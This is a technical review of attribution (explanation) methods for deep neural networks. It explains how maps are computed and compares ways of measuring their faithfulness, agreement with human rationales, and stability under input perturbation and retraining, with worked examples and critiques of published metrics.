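# Judging explanations of deep networks by their stability and their agreement with human explanations

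## Attribution maps and what it means to trust one

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic whose weights come from training. Engineers can inspect every weight and still not know why the network labelled a particular photograph "wolf". An attribution method tries to explain a trained network's output for one input by giving each part of that input (a pixel, a patch, a word) a number for its importance to the output. The complete set of numbers is an attribution map.

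Suppose a network scores greyscale images for how much they look like a vertical bar, and its input is a three-by-three square of pixels with a bright middle column. The attribution map for that image is nine numbers, perhaps 0.3 for each pixel in the middle column and 0 for the other six. Software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap over the image, which here would highlight the middle column. For text, the map is a weight on each word. A network that rates film reviews might give "a slow but lovely film" a high score, and the map might assign 1.00 to "lovely", −0.20 to "slow", 0.15 to "film", 0.10 to "but" and 0.05 to "a". The negative weight means that "slow" lowered the score.

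A map can look sensible and still be wrong about the network, and different methods often produce different maps. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, ran nine popular methods on one photograph of a bird and got maps that vary a great deal. Much of that variation comes from how the methods compute attribution scores.

### How the main methods compute a map

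The simplest method uses the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a tiny change in each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, with the derivatives of the class score as weights. Their map shows the absolute value of each derivative and takes one backward pass through the network to compute.

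An input can affect a network's output and still have a gradient of zero if the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so attribution based on the gradient assigns no importance to x, even though it is the only input.

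Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presents the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Any pixel stored as 0 therefore gets an importance of 0, whatever its role. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues note in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that if black is stored as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly.

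Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (for images, usually a black one) and adds up gradients along the straight line from there to the real input x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so x receives an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in output.

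SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The averaging also works with other gradient-based methods.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a late layer of an image network instead of on the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. It then stretches the resulting coarse map, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper, to the size of the image.

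*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME makes thousands of copies of an input with random words deleted or random patches greyed out, and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the attribution map.

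SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It is calculated by switching the input's parts on one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step, and averaging each part's contribution over every possible order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that within the class of additive explanations, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels and therefore 10,000! orders, which is too many to average over, so in practice people approximate.

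RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers the image with random masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if we ignore a smoothing step in how the masks are made, a pixel's importance is the model's average output over the masks that leave it visible: a_i = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1], where f is the model, x is the image, M is the mask and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

### Why the correct map is usually unknown

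When attribution maps disagree, even complete knowledge of the model may not show which one is right. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a "network" that outputs the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path and so alone determines the output. The Shapley calculation gives each input half the credit, because the output changes only when the last input moves from its baseline, and each input is equally likely to be last. Although this function is fully known, Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

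In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace disagreements between methods to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a part to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the actual input, which perturbed inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. On their account, asking which of two maps is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. They report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical orderings). They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

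Axioms can narrow the choice of attribution method but can't settle it, because someone who rejects the axioms has no reason to accept the method they single out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy their axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since supplied four alternative sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients.

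With a real network, it is also hard to know why a map highlights a strange region. The method may have failed, or the network may really depend on that region. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) describe four cases, in which a sound or flawed model is paired with a faithful or unfaithful explanation. They point out that a person looking at the heatmap cannot tell which case applies. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already met this problem, because every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors of the method, errors of the model and side effects of altering the input.

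Sometimes the features that matter to a model are known. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any one document, so they knew exactly which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence about LIME on small transparent models, but it does not automatically carry over to deep image networks, where nobody has such a list.

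So researchers rely on proxies, measurable properties that a good map ought to have. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose such measures, sorted them into 41 groups, and observed that few come with a threshold for what counts as good.

### Faithfulness, human agreement and stability

Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. A common way to estimate it is a perturbation test, which removes or alters the parts of the input marked important and measures the change in the output.

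A *human rationale* is the parts of the input that a person marks as the reason for a label. Human agreement, often called plausibility, is how closely a map matches human rationales. Stability is how little the map changes when something that should not matter changes.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other images, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal. Snow was a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task.

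Suppose this classifier has called a husky a wolf, and we have three maps explaining that decision. The first highlights the snow. It is faithful but agrees poorly with human explanations, because a person asked to mark the evidence for "wolf" would mark the animal. The second highlights the ears and muzzle, which matches what people mark but does not show what this classifier relied on. The third is a fixed disc in the centre of the frame, the same for every image and every model, so it contains no information about the classifier. It is still perfectly stable, and it may even score decently on human agreement because photographers tend to centre their subject.

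The map was useful here because it was faithful, even though it looked odd. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

Faithfulness and stability can also conflict. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added noise to an image, too faint for a person to see, and plotted the derivatives for one pixel as they did so. The derivatives swung sharply even though the classification stayed correct. A gradient map that reflects these swings is faithful to the network's local behaviour but unstable. They conjecture that the swings are mostly meaningless and that the average derivative is more informative about how the network classifies, but they allow that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might matter to the network. Because they had no ground truth, they judged SmoothGrad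 partly by whether its highlights fell on the object, which is a test of human agreement.

### What has to change for a map to be unstable

The word "stability" covers at least three different experiments, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

*Input stability* is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly and the model stays the same. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues call this continuity. *Retraining stability* is how little the map for one input changes when the model is trained again on slightly different data. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) studies this as "algorithmic stability", a term from learning theory, and bases two scores on it, MeGe and ReCo. Fel and colleagues warn that their term is unrelated to the "Stability" of explanations in earlier work by Bhatt and colleagues. "Consistency" also has different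 meanings across papers. Dembinsky and colleagues' review uses it for getting the same explanation on repeated runs, while Fel and colleagues use it for the requirement that models which contradict each other should have different explanations.

*Sampling stability* measures how little an explanation changes when the explainer is rerun on the same input and model with new random draws. LIME, RISE, SmoothGrad and sampled versions of SHAP all depend on such draws. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline are deterministic, so they score perfectly by construction, which shouldn't count in their favor.

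The size of the effect is easy to estimate for RISE. Suppose 2,000 masks leave a given pixel visible, and the network's output varies across them with a standard deviation of 0.2. The pixel's average then has a standard error of 0.2/√2000, or about 0.0045. Two distant pixels whose true averages differ by only 0.002 will often switch order in the ranking from one run to the next. Using four times as many masks would halve the standard error but take four times as much computation.

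Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because copies far from the original carry little weight. This argument seems incomplete, since giving most copies little weight also makes the fit depend on fewer of them, which tends to make it noisier. LIME also keeps only a fixed number of words or patches, so a small change in the sampled copies can drop a feature from the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. According to Deng and colleagues, several later variants, including S-LIME, BayLIME and OptiLIME, differ from the original mainly in how they try to stabilize the sampling.

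Sampling noise also affects the other two measurements. If a LIME map changes after a small change to the input, some of the difference may come from new random samples. Running LIME twice on the original input shows how much the map varies from sampling alone.

### Comparing two maps

All three experiments end with a comparison of two maps, whose similarity can be measured in several ways.

| Measure | How it works | What it ignores |
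|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | Ranks all parts by importance in each map and correlates the ranks | The size of the numbers |
| Cosine similarity | Multiplies the maps part by part, sums, and divides by the product of their lengths | Overall scale, and in effect most of what happens among small values |
| SSIM (structural similarity index) | Slides a window over two images and compares local brightness, contrast and pattern | Anything without a spatial layout, so it does not suit lists of words |
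| Top-k overlap | Counts how many of the k most important parts the maps share, divided by k | Everything outside the top k, and the order within it |

They can disagree badly. Take the map for "a slow but lovely film" from earlier, drop the minus sign, and set it beside a map from a second method:

| | a | slow | but | lovely | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
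| Second map | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The cosine similarity is 420/430, or 0.98, because "lovely" dominates both maps. For Spearman, the differences in rank are 3, 3, 1, 0 and 1. Their squares sum to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 20/(5 × 24) = 0. The maps are therefore nearly identical by cosine similarity but unrelated by Spearman correlation. Top-k overlap is 1 for k = 1 and one half for k = 2, since the second most important word is "slow" in one map and "a" in the other. Cosine similarity is the better measure here for someone who only wants to know which word mattered most, but it hides the maps' disagreement about whether "slow" counted for anything.

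This weakness of Spearman correlation is worse on images. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, often mostly background, and the measure gives the order of the background pixels as much weight as the order of the pixels that matter.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues chose one minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation as their distance because they considered an attribution map to be essentially a ranking. They had also tried distances based on SSIM, the Dice coefficient (a measure of overlap), the Wasserstein distance (the effort needed to reshape one map into the other) and plain numerical differences, and they describe the choice of measure as an open problem. Because they take the absolute value, a map whose ranking reversed completely would count as unchanged, though this is unlikely to matter much in practice.

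None of these measures shows whether two maps are alike because the network used the same evidence. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues point out that a network may respond to different visual features at the same location, or to the same feature after it has moved, so they only compare maps of the same image. Even then, multiplying by the input can inflate the score. Gradient times input assigns zero to every black pixel under any model, so two maps of an object on a black background will agree over the whole background, however different the two networks are.

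## Measuring stability when the input changes slightly

Researchers measure input stability in five steps:

1. Choose the perturbations, meaning the kind, size and number of changes. Most studies add faint random noise.
2. Run the model on each perturbed input. Either drop the inputs whose prediction changed or keep them all.
3. Compute the map for each remaining input, with the same settings as before.
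4. Measure the distance between each new map and the original. Some scores then divide this by the size of the change in the input or in the model.
5. Take the maximum or the mean over the perturbations.

Studies usually repeat this for a hundred or more inputs. In the formulas below, lower scores mean more stable maps, and zero is perfect.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the map by the change in the input, and search for the nearby input that makes this ratio largest:

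$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

Here Φ(x) is the attribution map for input x, ε is the radius of the search, and ‖·‖₂ is straight-line distance. An estimate of 5 means that somewhere within the radius, the map changes five times as much as the input. A function is Lipschitz continuous if this ratio has an upper limit across all pairs of inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a local version because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs.

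They want the ratio to be small because an explanation of one prediction should also hold for nearly identical inputs. Someone might also use the map as a simple stand-in to predict how the model will treat similar inputs, which only works if the map stays about the same.

In their experiments, the radius was 0.1, and an optimiser searched for the worst nearby input. It had 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so this should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable. Even so, methods that perturb the input, including these two, were less stable than gradient-based ones. Gradient-based methods could also be unstable. For one photograph, the optimiser found a nearly identical copy whose gradient map looked remarkably different, even though the network's probability for "bull mastiff" changed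 only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

Small continuous changes make little sense for some data, such as the categories in a criminal record. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare only real test examples that lie within ε of each other. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but it can detect instability only where the test set contains close neighbours.

The estimate also depends on the scale of the map. If we multiply every number in a map by ten, the heatmap looks the same but the estimate is ten times larger. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and that they use the estimate to compare methods. This comparison is fair only if the maps are on the same scale.

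### Correct maps with a terrible score

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), and we explain it with the gradient. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), because only x₁ affects the output there. At (0.99, 1.00) it is (0, 1). The gradients are √2 apart and the inputs are 0.01 × √2 apart, so the Lipschitz ratio is 100, even though both gradients are correct and the output is 1.00 at both points.

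A closer point gives a larger ratio. The gradient flips as soon as x₂ overtakes x₁, and the nearest tie to (1.00, 0.99) is at (0.995, 0.995), half as far away as the point we just used. Just past the tie, the ratio is 200. In general, if x₁ and x₂ differ by g, the estimate is 2/g, which grows without limit as g shrinks. ReLU networks have the same problem because their gradients are constant within regions of the input space and jump at the borders.

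Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, deal with this by leaving out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a radius r:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|$$

They point out that the Lipschitz estimate can be unbounded for the gradients of a ReLU network, whereas max-sensitivity is finite as long as the values in the map are. This makes max-sensitivity easier to estimate from random samples. Max-sensitivity is at most the Lipschitz estimate times the radius. In our example, it is √2 (about 1.41), however close the tie is.

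But 1.41 is also the highest max-sensitivity this function's gradient can have, so two correct maps still get the worst possible score. Removing the division fixed the arithmetic but not the underlying problem, which is that the model itself switches from one input to the other.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with the noise affecting its predictions differently from image to image. Someone debugging the classifier probably wants the explanation to include the noise. Someone using it to understand the phenomenon it models would rather see only the features it uses consistently, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that for this purpose the explanation may need to be more stable than the model. This seems reasonable, but such an explanation would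 leave out some of what the network used for a particular input.

### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz estimate ignores what happens inside the model and assumes that the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points arranged in circles. Some perturbed points kept their predicted class while the network's internal activations moved close to those of the other class. A faithful map should change then, so they propose measuring the change in the map relative to the change in the model's behavior.

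They start with relative input stability (RIS), which still uses the input:

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min} \right)}$$

The inner divisions work entry by entry, so the score compares the percentage change in the map with the percentage change in the input. Multiplying the whole map by ten therefore no longer changes the score. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero when the input barely changes.

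Relative representation stability (RRS) replaces the input in the denominator with the activations of a hidden layer. Relative output stability (ROS) is for models whose internals are not available, and its denominator uses the plain difference between the output scores before the model converts them to a class. All three measures count only perturbed inputs that keep the predicted class. Agarwal and colleagues also include this condition in the Lipschitz estimate, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's formula doesn't.

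A percentage change can't be calculated when the starting value is zero. In the earlier example, going from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) changes the second number in the gradient map from 0 to 1, so calculating its percentage change means dividing by zero. The constant ε_min doesn't help, since it only keeps the denominator of the whole fraction from being zero. Software has to replace the zero in the gradient map with some other number. If it uses 0.001, the numerator of the whole fraction is about 1,000, and if it uses 0.000001, the numerator is about 1,000,000.

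The three scores also disagree about this pair of points. Suppose a small network computes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with one hidden unit for each term, and suppose that both the replacement for zero and ε_min are 0.001:

| Score | What it divides by | Size of that change here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIS | Relative change in the input | 0.014 | About 70,000 |
| RRS | Relative change in the hidden layer | 1.0 | About 1,000 |
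| ROS | Change in the output | 0, so ε_min applies | About 1,000,000 |

RRS is the most lenient because it reflects the network's switch between routes, which changed the second hidden unit from 0.01 to 0. ROS is the harshest because the output didn't change. But RRS also depends on how we build the network. If we write the same function as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the gradients stay the same, but the second hidden unit goes from 0 to 0.01, which causes another division by zero.

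A zero in the input has the opposite effect. If a black pixel has the value 0 and we add a little noise to it, the percentage change in the input is infinite, so RIS falls to zero and the map looks perfectly stable.

Problems of this sort may lie behind some odd results in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026). The paper applies RIS to a related kind of map, which shows what made a model uncertain instead of what determined its prediction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, average RIS was below 0.04 for every method. On a table of wine measurements, a few extreme outliers drove the averages, which ran from 4.5 to 510. A sampled version of SHAP got the best score, although its rankings for the same wine had a correlation of only about 0.01 from one run to the next. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the mean is the wrong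 summary for RIS. They mention "numerical instabilities" but don't name zeros as the cause. Near-zero entries in the maps would explain the outliers, and black pixels could explain the MNIST results if the images weren't rescaled first.

### How radius, norm and sample size change the score

With a small enough radius, the gradient of a ReLU network almost always scores zero, because the perturbed inputs all stay within one linear region. With a large radius, the perturbed inputs may differ enough that their explanations should differ too. A score computed at a single radius is therefore hard to interpret unless the radius is reported with it.

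The norm, the rule for measuring distance, determines what "within 0.1" means. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define their estimate with a ball but search a box, where each input value can change independently by up to 0.1, because it is easier to optimise over. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.1 lets the typical pixel change by 0.1/√784, or 0.0036, about one grey level out of 255. The box lets every pixel change by about 25 grey levels at once.

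Choosing a ball or a box as the neighborhood can change whether an explanation is judged stable. At (1.00, 0.85), the nearest tie for our maximum function is (0.925, 0.925), at a distance of 0.106. Because this tie is outside the ball but inside the box, the gradient map scores a perfect 0 on both measures over the ball, while over the box its Lipschitz estimate is 13 and its max-sensitivity is 1.41.

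The measured maximum also depends on how many perturbations we try. At (1.00, 0.87), only about 1.4% of the ball lies beyond the tie. The chance that at least one random perturbation flips the gradient is 13% with 10 perturbations, 50% with 50 and 94% with 200. Max-sensitivity is 1.41 if one does and 0 otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues used 50 perturbations per input. The maximum over a random sample can fall below the true maximum but never exceed it, and the gap is likely to be larger for images, which have far more directions to search.

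The mean doesn't have this problem. In the same example its expected value is 0.019 whether we draw ten perturbations or ten thousand, but a reader couldn't tell from such a small value that the map sometimes reverses completely. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) use the mean in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* because they want to know how maps behave under ordinary noise, not in the worst case. Someone worried about an adversary who picks the perturbation needs the maximum, preferably found with an optimiser.

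### Keeping only unchanged predictions

If a perturbation changes the model's prediction from "cat" to "dog", the attribution map should change too, and counting this as instability would wrongly penalize the attribution method for a change in the model's output. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's (2026) benchmark, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), therefore compares maps only when the model's top class stays the same. It also reports the share of pairs that pass this filter, called the retention rate. Agarwal and colleagues' formulas already included the filter in 2022, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar present it as something earlier metrics lacked. Reporting retention alongside the scores is the more useful addition.

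The filter checks only whether the top class stays the same, so a prediction can fall from 95% confidence to 40% and still pass. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge this and leave a confidence threshold for later work. The filter can also keep different images for different networks. Under rotation, one of their networks kept 68% of its ImageNet predictions and another kept 36%, so comparing the two networks partly means comparing different sets of images.

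The benchmark covers four attribution methods, four networks and three image collections. Its five perturbations are a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and JPEG compression. It compares the attribution maps for the original and perturbed images by averaging three similarity scores: SSIM, Spearman correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest values. A higher average means a more stable explanation.

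*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* reports inconsistent retention rates. It gives averages of 0.1% for the shift, 0.8% for brightness and 1.0% for JPEG compression, but 63.3% for ImageNet as a whole. According to its supplement, these three perturbations each kept fewer than 0.1% of predictions on ImageNet. The 63.3% matches ImageNet's average for rotation and noise alone, and the average over all five perturbations is about 25%. The paper's 30.9% average for rotation is also wrong if the supplement is right. The twelve rotation rates there average 49%, and we get 30.9% only by counting the four ImageNet rates as zero. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also state that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, but a rate below 0.1% would leave fewer than 40 of their 40,000 ImageNet images.

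The near-zero rates are hard to believe. Rotating a 224-pixel image by 15 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about 29 pixels and leaves black corners, yet three of the four networks kept their prediction for more than half of the ImageNet images. A 20-pixel shift moves everything by less than that and leaves one black strip, yet reportedly almost no predictions survived. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the low rates to black borders, saturated brightness and compression artefacts. I think it is more likely that a mistake was made in preparing those three sets of images than that the networks keep their predictions under heavy noise but lose them after a small shift.

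Two of the three image collections have a further problem. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged them and kept output layers made for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because they reasoned that the same layer handles both images in a pair. The comparison is consistent, but the maps explain why a network chose an ImageNet label rather than one of CIFAR-10's ten. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they added a new 80-category output layer and did no fine-tuning, so those predictions may come from an untrained layer.

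This leaves rotation and noise on ImageNet. The supplement gives these scores for ResNet-50, a standard image network (GradientSHAP is a gradient-based approximation to SHAP):

| Method | Noise | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.877 | 0.726 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 0.471 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.572 | 0.470 |
| LIME | 0.470 | 0.410 |

Grad-CAM also comes first and LIME last on the other three networks, so the order is probably right for these two perturbations. The exact values are less trustworthy, because the paper gives Grad-CAM's overall ImageNet score as 0.722 but its averages for the individual networks range from 0.790 to 0.829.

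The Spearman figures are also easy to misread because FASS rescales the correlation to run from 0 to 1, so unrelated maps score 0.5. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking on ImageNet, which scores 0.58, as "comparatively preserved", but that score is a correlation of only 0.16 on the usual scale of -1 to 1.

### Realigning shifted and rotated maps

When an object moves within an image, a faithful map should move with it, but comparing the two maps pixel by pixel would count that movement as instability. Suppose a strip of six pixels has the map (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the object moves two pixels to the right. The new map is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so the two most important pixels in each map don't overlap, even though the map correctly followed the object.

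Before comparing the two maps, we move the second one back. If τ is the shift or rotation, we compare Φ(x) with τ⁻¹(Φ(τ(x))) and leave out any pixels that τ moved off the edge of the image. Rotating a map back blurs it slightly, so it is fairer to also rotate the original map by the same angle and then back.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar note that rotations and shifts break the alignment between maps, but they don't describe any step to restore it. They conclude that rotation destabilises maps more than noise does, so tests using only noise overestimate stability. Some of that difference must come from the misalignment, and their results don't show how much.

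### Which maps score well

A map that is the same for every input gets a perfect score. Φ(x) − Φ(x′) is always zero, so the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity are zero, and so are the relative scores if the map contains no zeros. Yeh and colleagues make this point about their own measure. The fixed disc in the husky example would therefore score better than every real attribution method, even if we excluded perturbed inputs that changed the prediction.

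Sengupta and colleagues compared a constant explainer with gradient times input. Their stability index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the map, so a perfectly stable explainer scores 1. Under input noise, the constant explainer had a Δ of 0 and scored 1, while gradient times input had a Δ of 0.136 and scored 0.88. When used for prediction, the features that gradient times input ranked highest explained 87% of the variance, while those that the constant explainer ranked highest explained none.

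Smoothing can move real methods towards the fixed map. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant that is inversely proportional to the scale of the added noise. For our maximum function, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 gives about (0.53, 0.47) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.47, 0.53) at (0.99, 1.00). The ratio drops from 100 to 5.6. But the map now divides the credit almost equally between the two inputs, even though the output at either point responds to only one of them.

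Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered the max-sensitivity of gradient maps from 1.16 to 0.59 on ImageNet but left it at 1.15 on CIFAR-10. Agarwal and colleagues found SmoothGrad the most stable of seven methods on RRS and ROS, by 12.7% on average. SmoothGrad can be expected to do well on these tests because it averages over small random changes to the input, the same kind of change the tests make.

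Coarse maps have a similar advantage. In FASS, Grad-CAM's grid for the convolutional networks is 7 by 7, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels and the map can't show fine changes. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this is why it scores highly, and they say that stability "does not imply correctness". Grad-CAM's lead may therefore be due more to its low resolution than to explaining the network better.

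Realignment removes part of the fixed map's advantage. If we shift an image by 20 pixels, the disc stays at the centre of the map. Moving the map back then puts the disc 20 pixels off centre, so it no longer matches the original. A map that gives every pixel the same importance still counts as stable, because moving it doesn't change it.

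## Measuring stability when the model is retrained

To measure retraining stability, researchers keep the input fixed, train the model again on slightly different data, and compare the maps from the two models. The idea comes from learning theory, where a training procedure is algorithmically stable if removing one example from the training set barely changes the result. A model that classifies a photograph correctly only when trained on it has probably memorised it, while a model that succeeds without that training must have learned something from the other examples. *Black box tests for algorithmic stability* lists good performance on new data among the known benefits of stability.

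Fel and colleagues apply this reasoning to attribution maps. Suppose a network recognises a panda in a training photograph, and the map highlights the black fur around its eyes. If we retrain the network without that photograph and the map still highlights the eyes, then other pandas in the training set support the explanation. If the highlight moves to the bamboo, the original explanation may have depended on that one photograph.

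The analogy with learning theory is loose, though. We can learn something about a model's errors from stability because every prediction has a label to compare it with. A map has no such label, so both networks could give the same wrong map. Fel and colleagues define an explanation's "generalizability" to include how faithfully it reflects the model's decision process, but they measure it by the distance between maps, which can't show whether either map is faithful.

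### Five models and two sets of distances

Removing one image at a time would mean training a new model for every image. Fel and colleagues remove a fifth of the data at a time instead:

1. Split the data at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Train five models in the same way, leaving out a different fold each time, and check that their accuracies are similar.
3. Compute a map for every image with each of the five models.
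4. For each image, take the one model that never trained on it, and measure the distance from its map to each of the other four maps.
5. Put the distance in a set called S⁼ if both models classified the image correctly, and in a set called S^≠ if exactly one did. Discard it if both were wrong.

Each image therefore gives at most four distances. The procedure never compares two models that both trained on the image, since they might agree only because they memorised it.

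Any two of the five models share three training folds, so a quarter of each model's training data is missing from the other's. This is a much larger change than removing one image. The models may also differ because they started from different random weights. Fel and colleagues treat training as deterministic in their formulas and don't measure how much of the distance comes from the data and how much from chance. Comparing five models also can't guarantee that a training procedure is stable. *Black box tests for algorithmic stability* proves limits on what any test can establish by running an algorithm on data and observing the results.

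### Calculating MeGe and ReCo

MeGe, short for mean generalizability, uses only the pairs in which both models were right:

$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean distance in } S^{=}}$$

Identical maps give a MeGe of 1, and larger distances give lower scores. If S⁼ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the mean is 0.2 and MeGe is 1/1.2, or 0.83.

ReCo, short for relative consistency, also uses the pairs in which one model was wrong. Fel and colleagues argue that the same explanation can't account for two contradictory predictions, so the distances in S^≠ should be larger than those in S⁼. ReCo measures how well a single threshold γ separates the two sets:

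$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\ \big[\text{TPR}(\gamma) + \text{TNR}(\gamma) - 1\big]$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is normally the share of S⁼ at or below the threshold, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of S^≠ above it. But the formulas that Fel and colleagues print divide by different totals, which gives what statisticians call predictive values. Their "TPR" is the share of distances at or below the threshold that belong to S⁼, and their "TNR" is the share of distances above it that belong to S^≠.

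The choice changes the score. Suppose S⁼ is still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and S^≠ is 0.25 and 0.6:

| Threshold | Score with the printed formulas | Score with the standard rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 + 2/4 − 1 = 0.50 | 1/3 + 1 − 1 = 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 1 + 2/3 − 1 = 0.67 | 2/3 + 1 − 1 = **0.67** |
| 0.25 | 2/3 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.17 | 2/3 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 3/4 + 1 − 1 = **0.75** | 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.50 |
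| 0.6 | Undefined, since no distance is larger | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

ReCo is 0.75 with the printed formulas and 0.67 with the standard rates, and the best threshold is different too.

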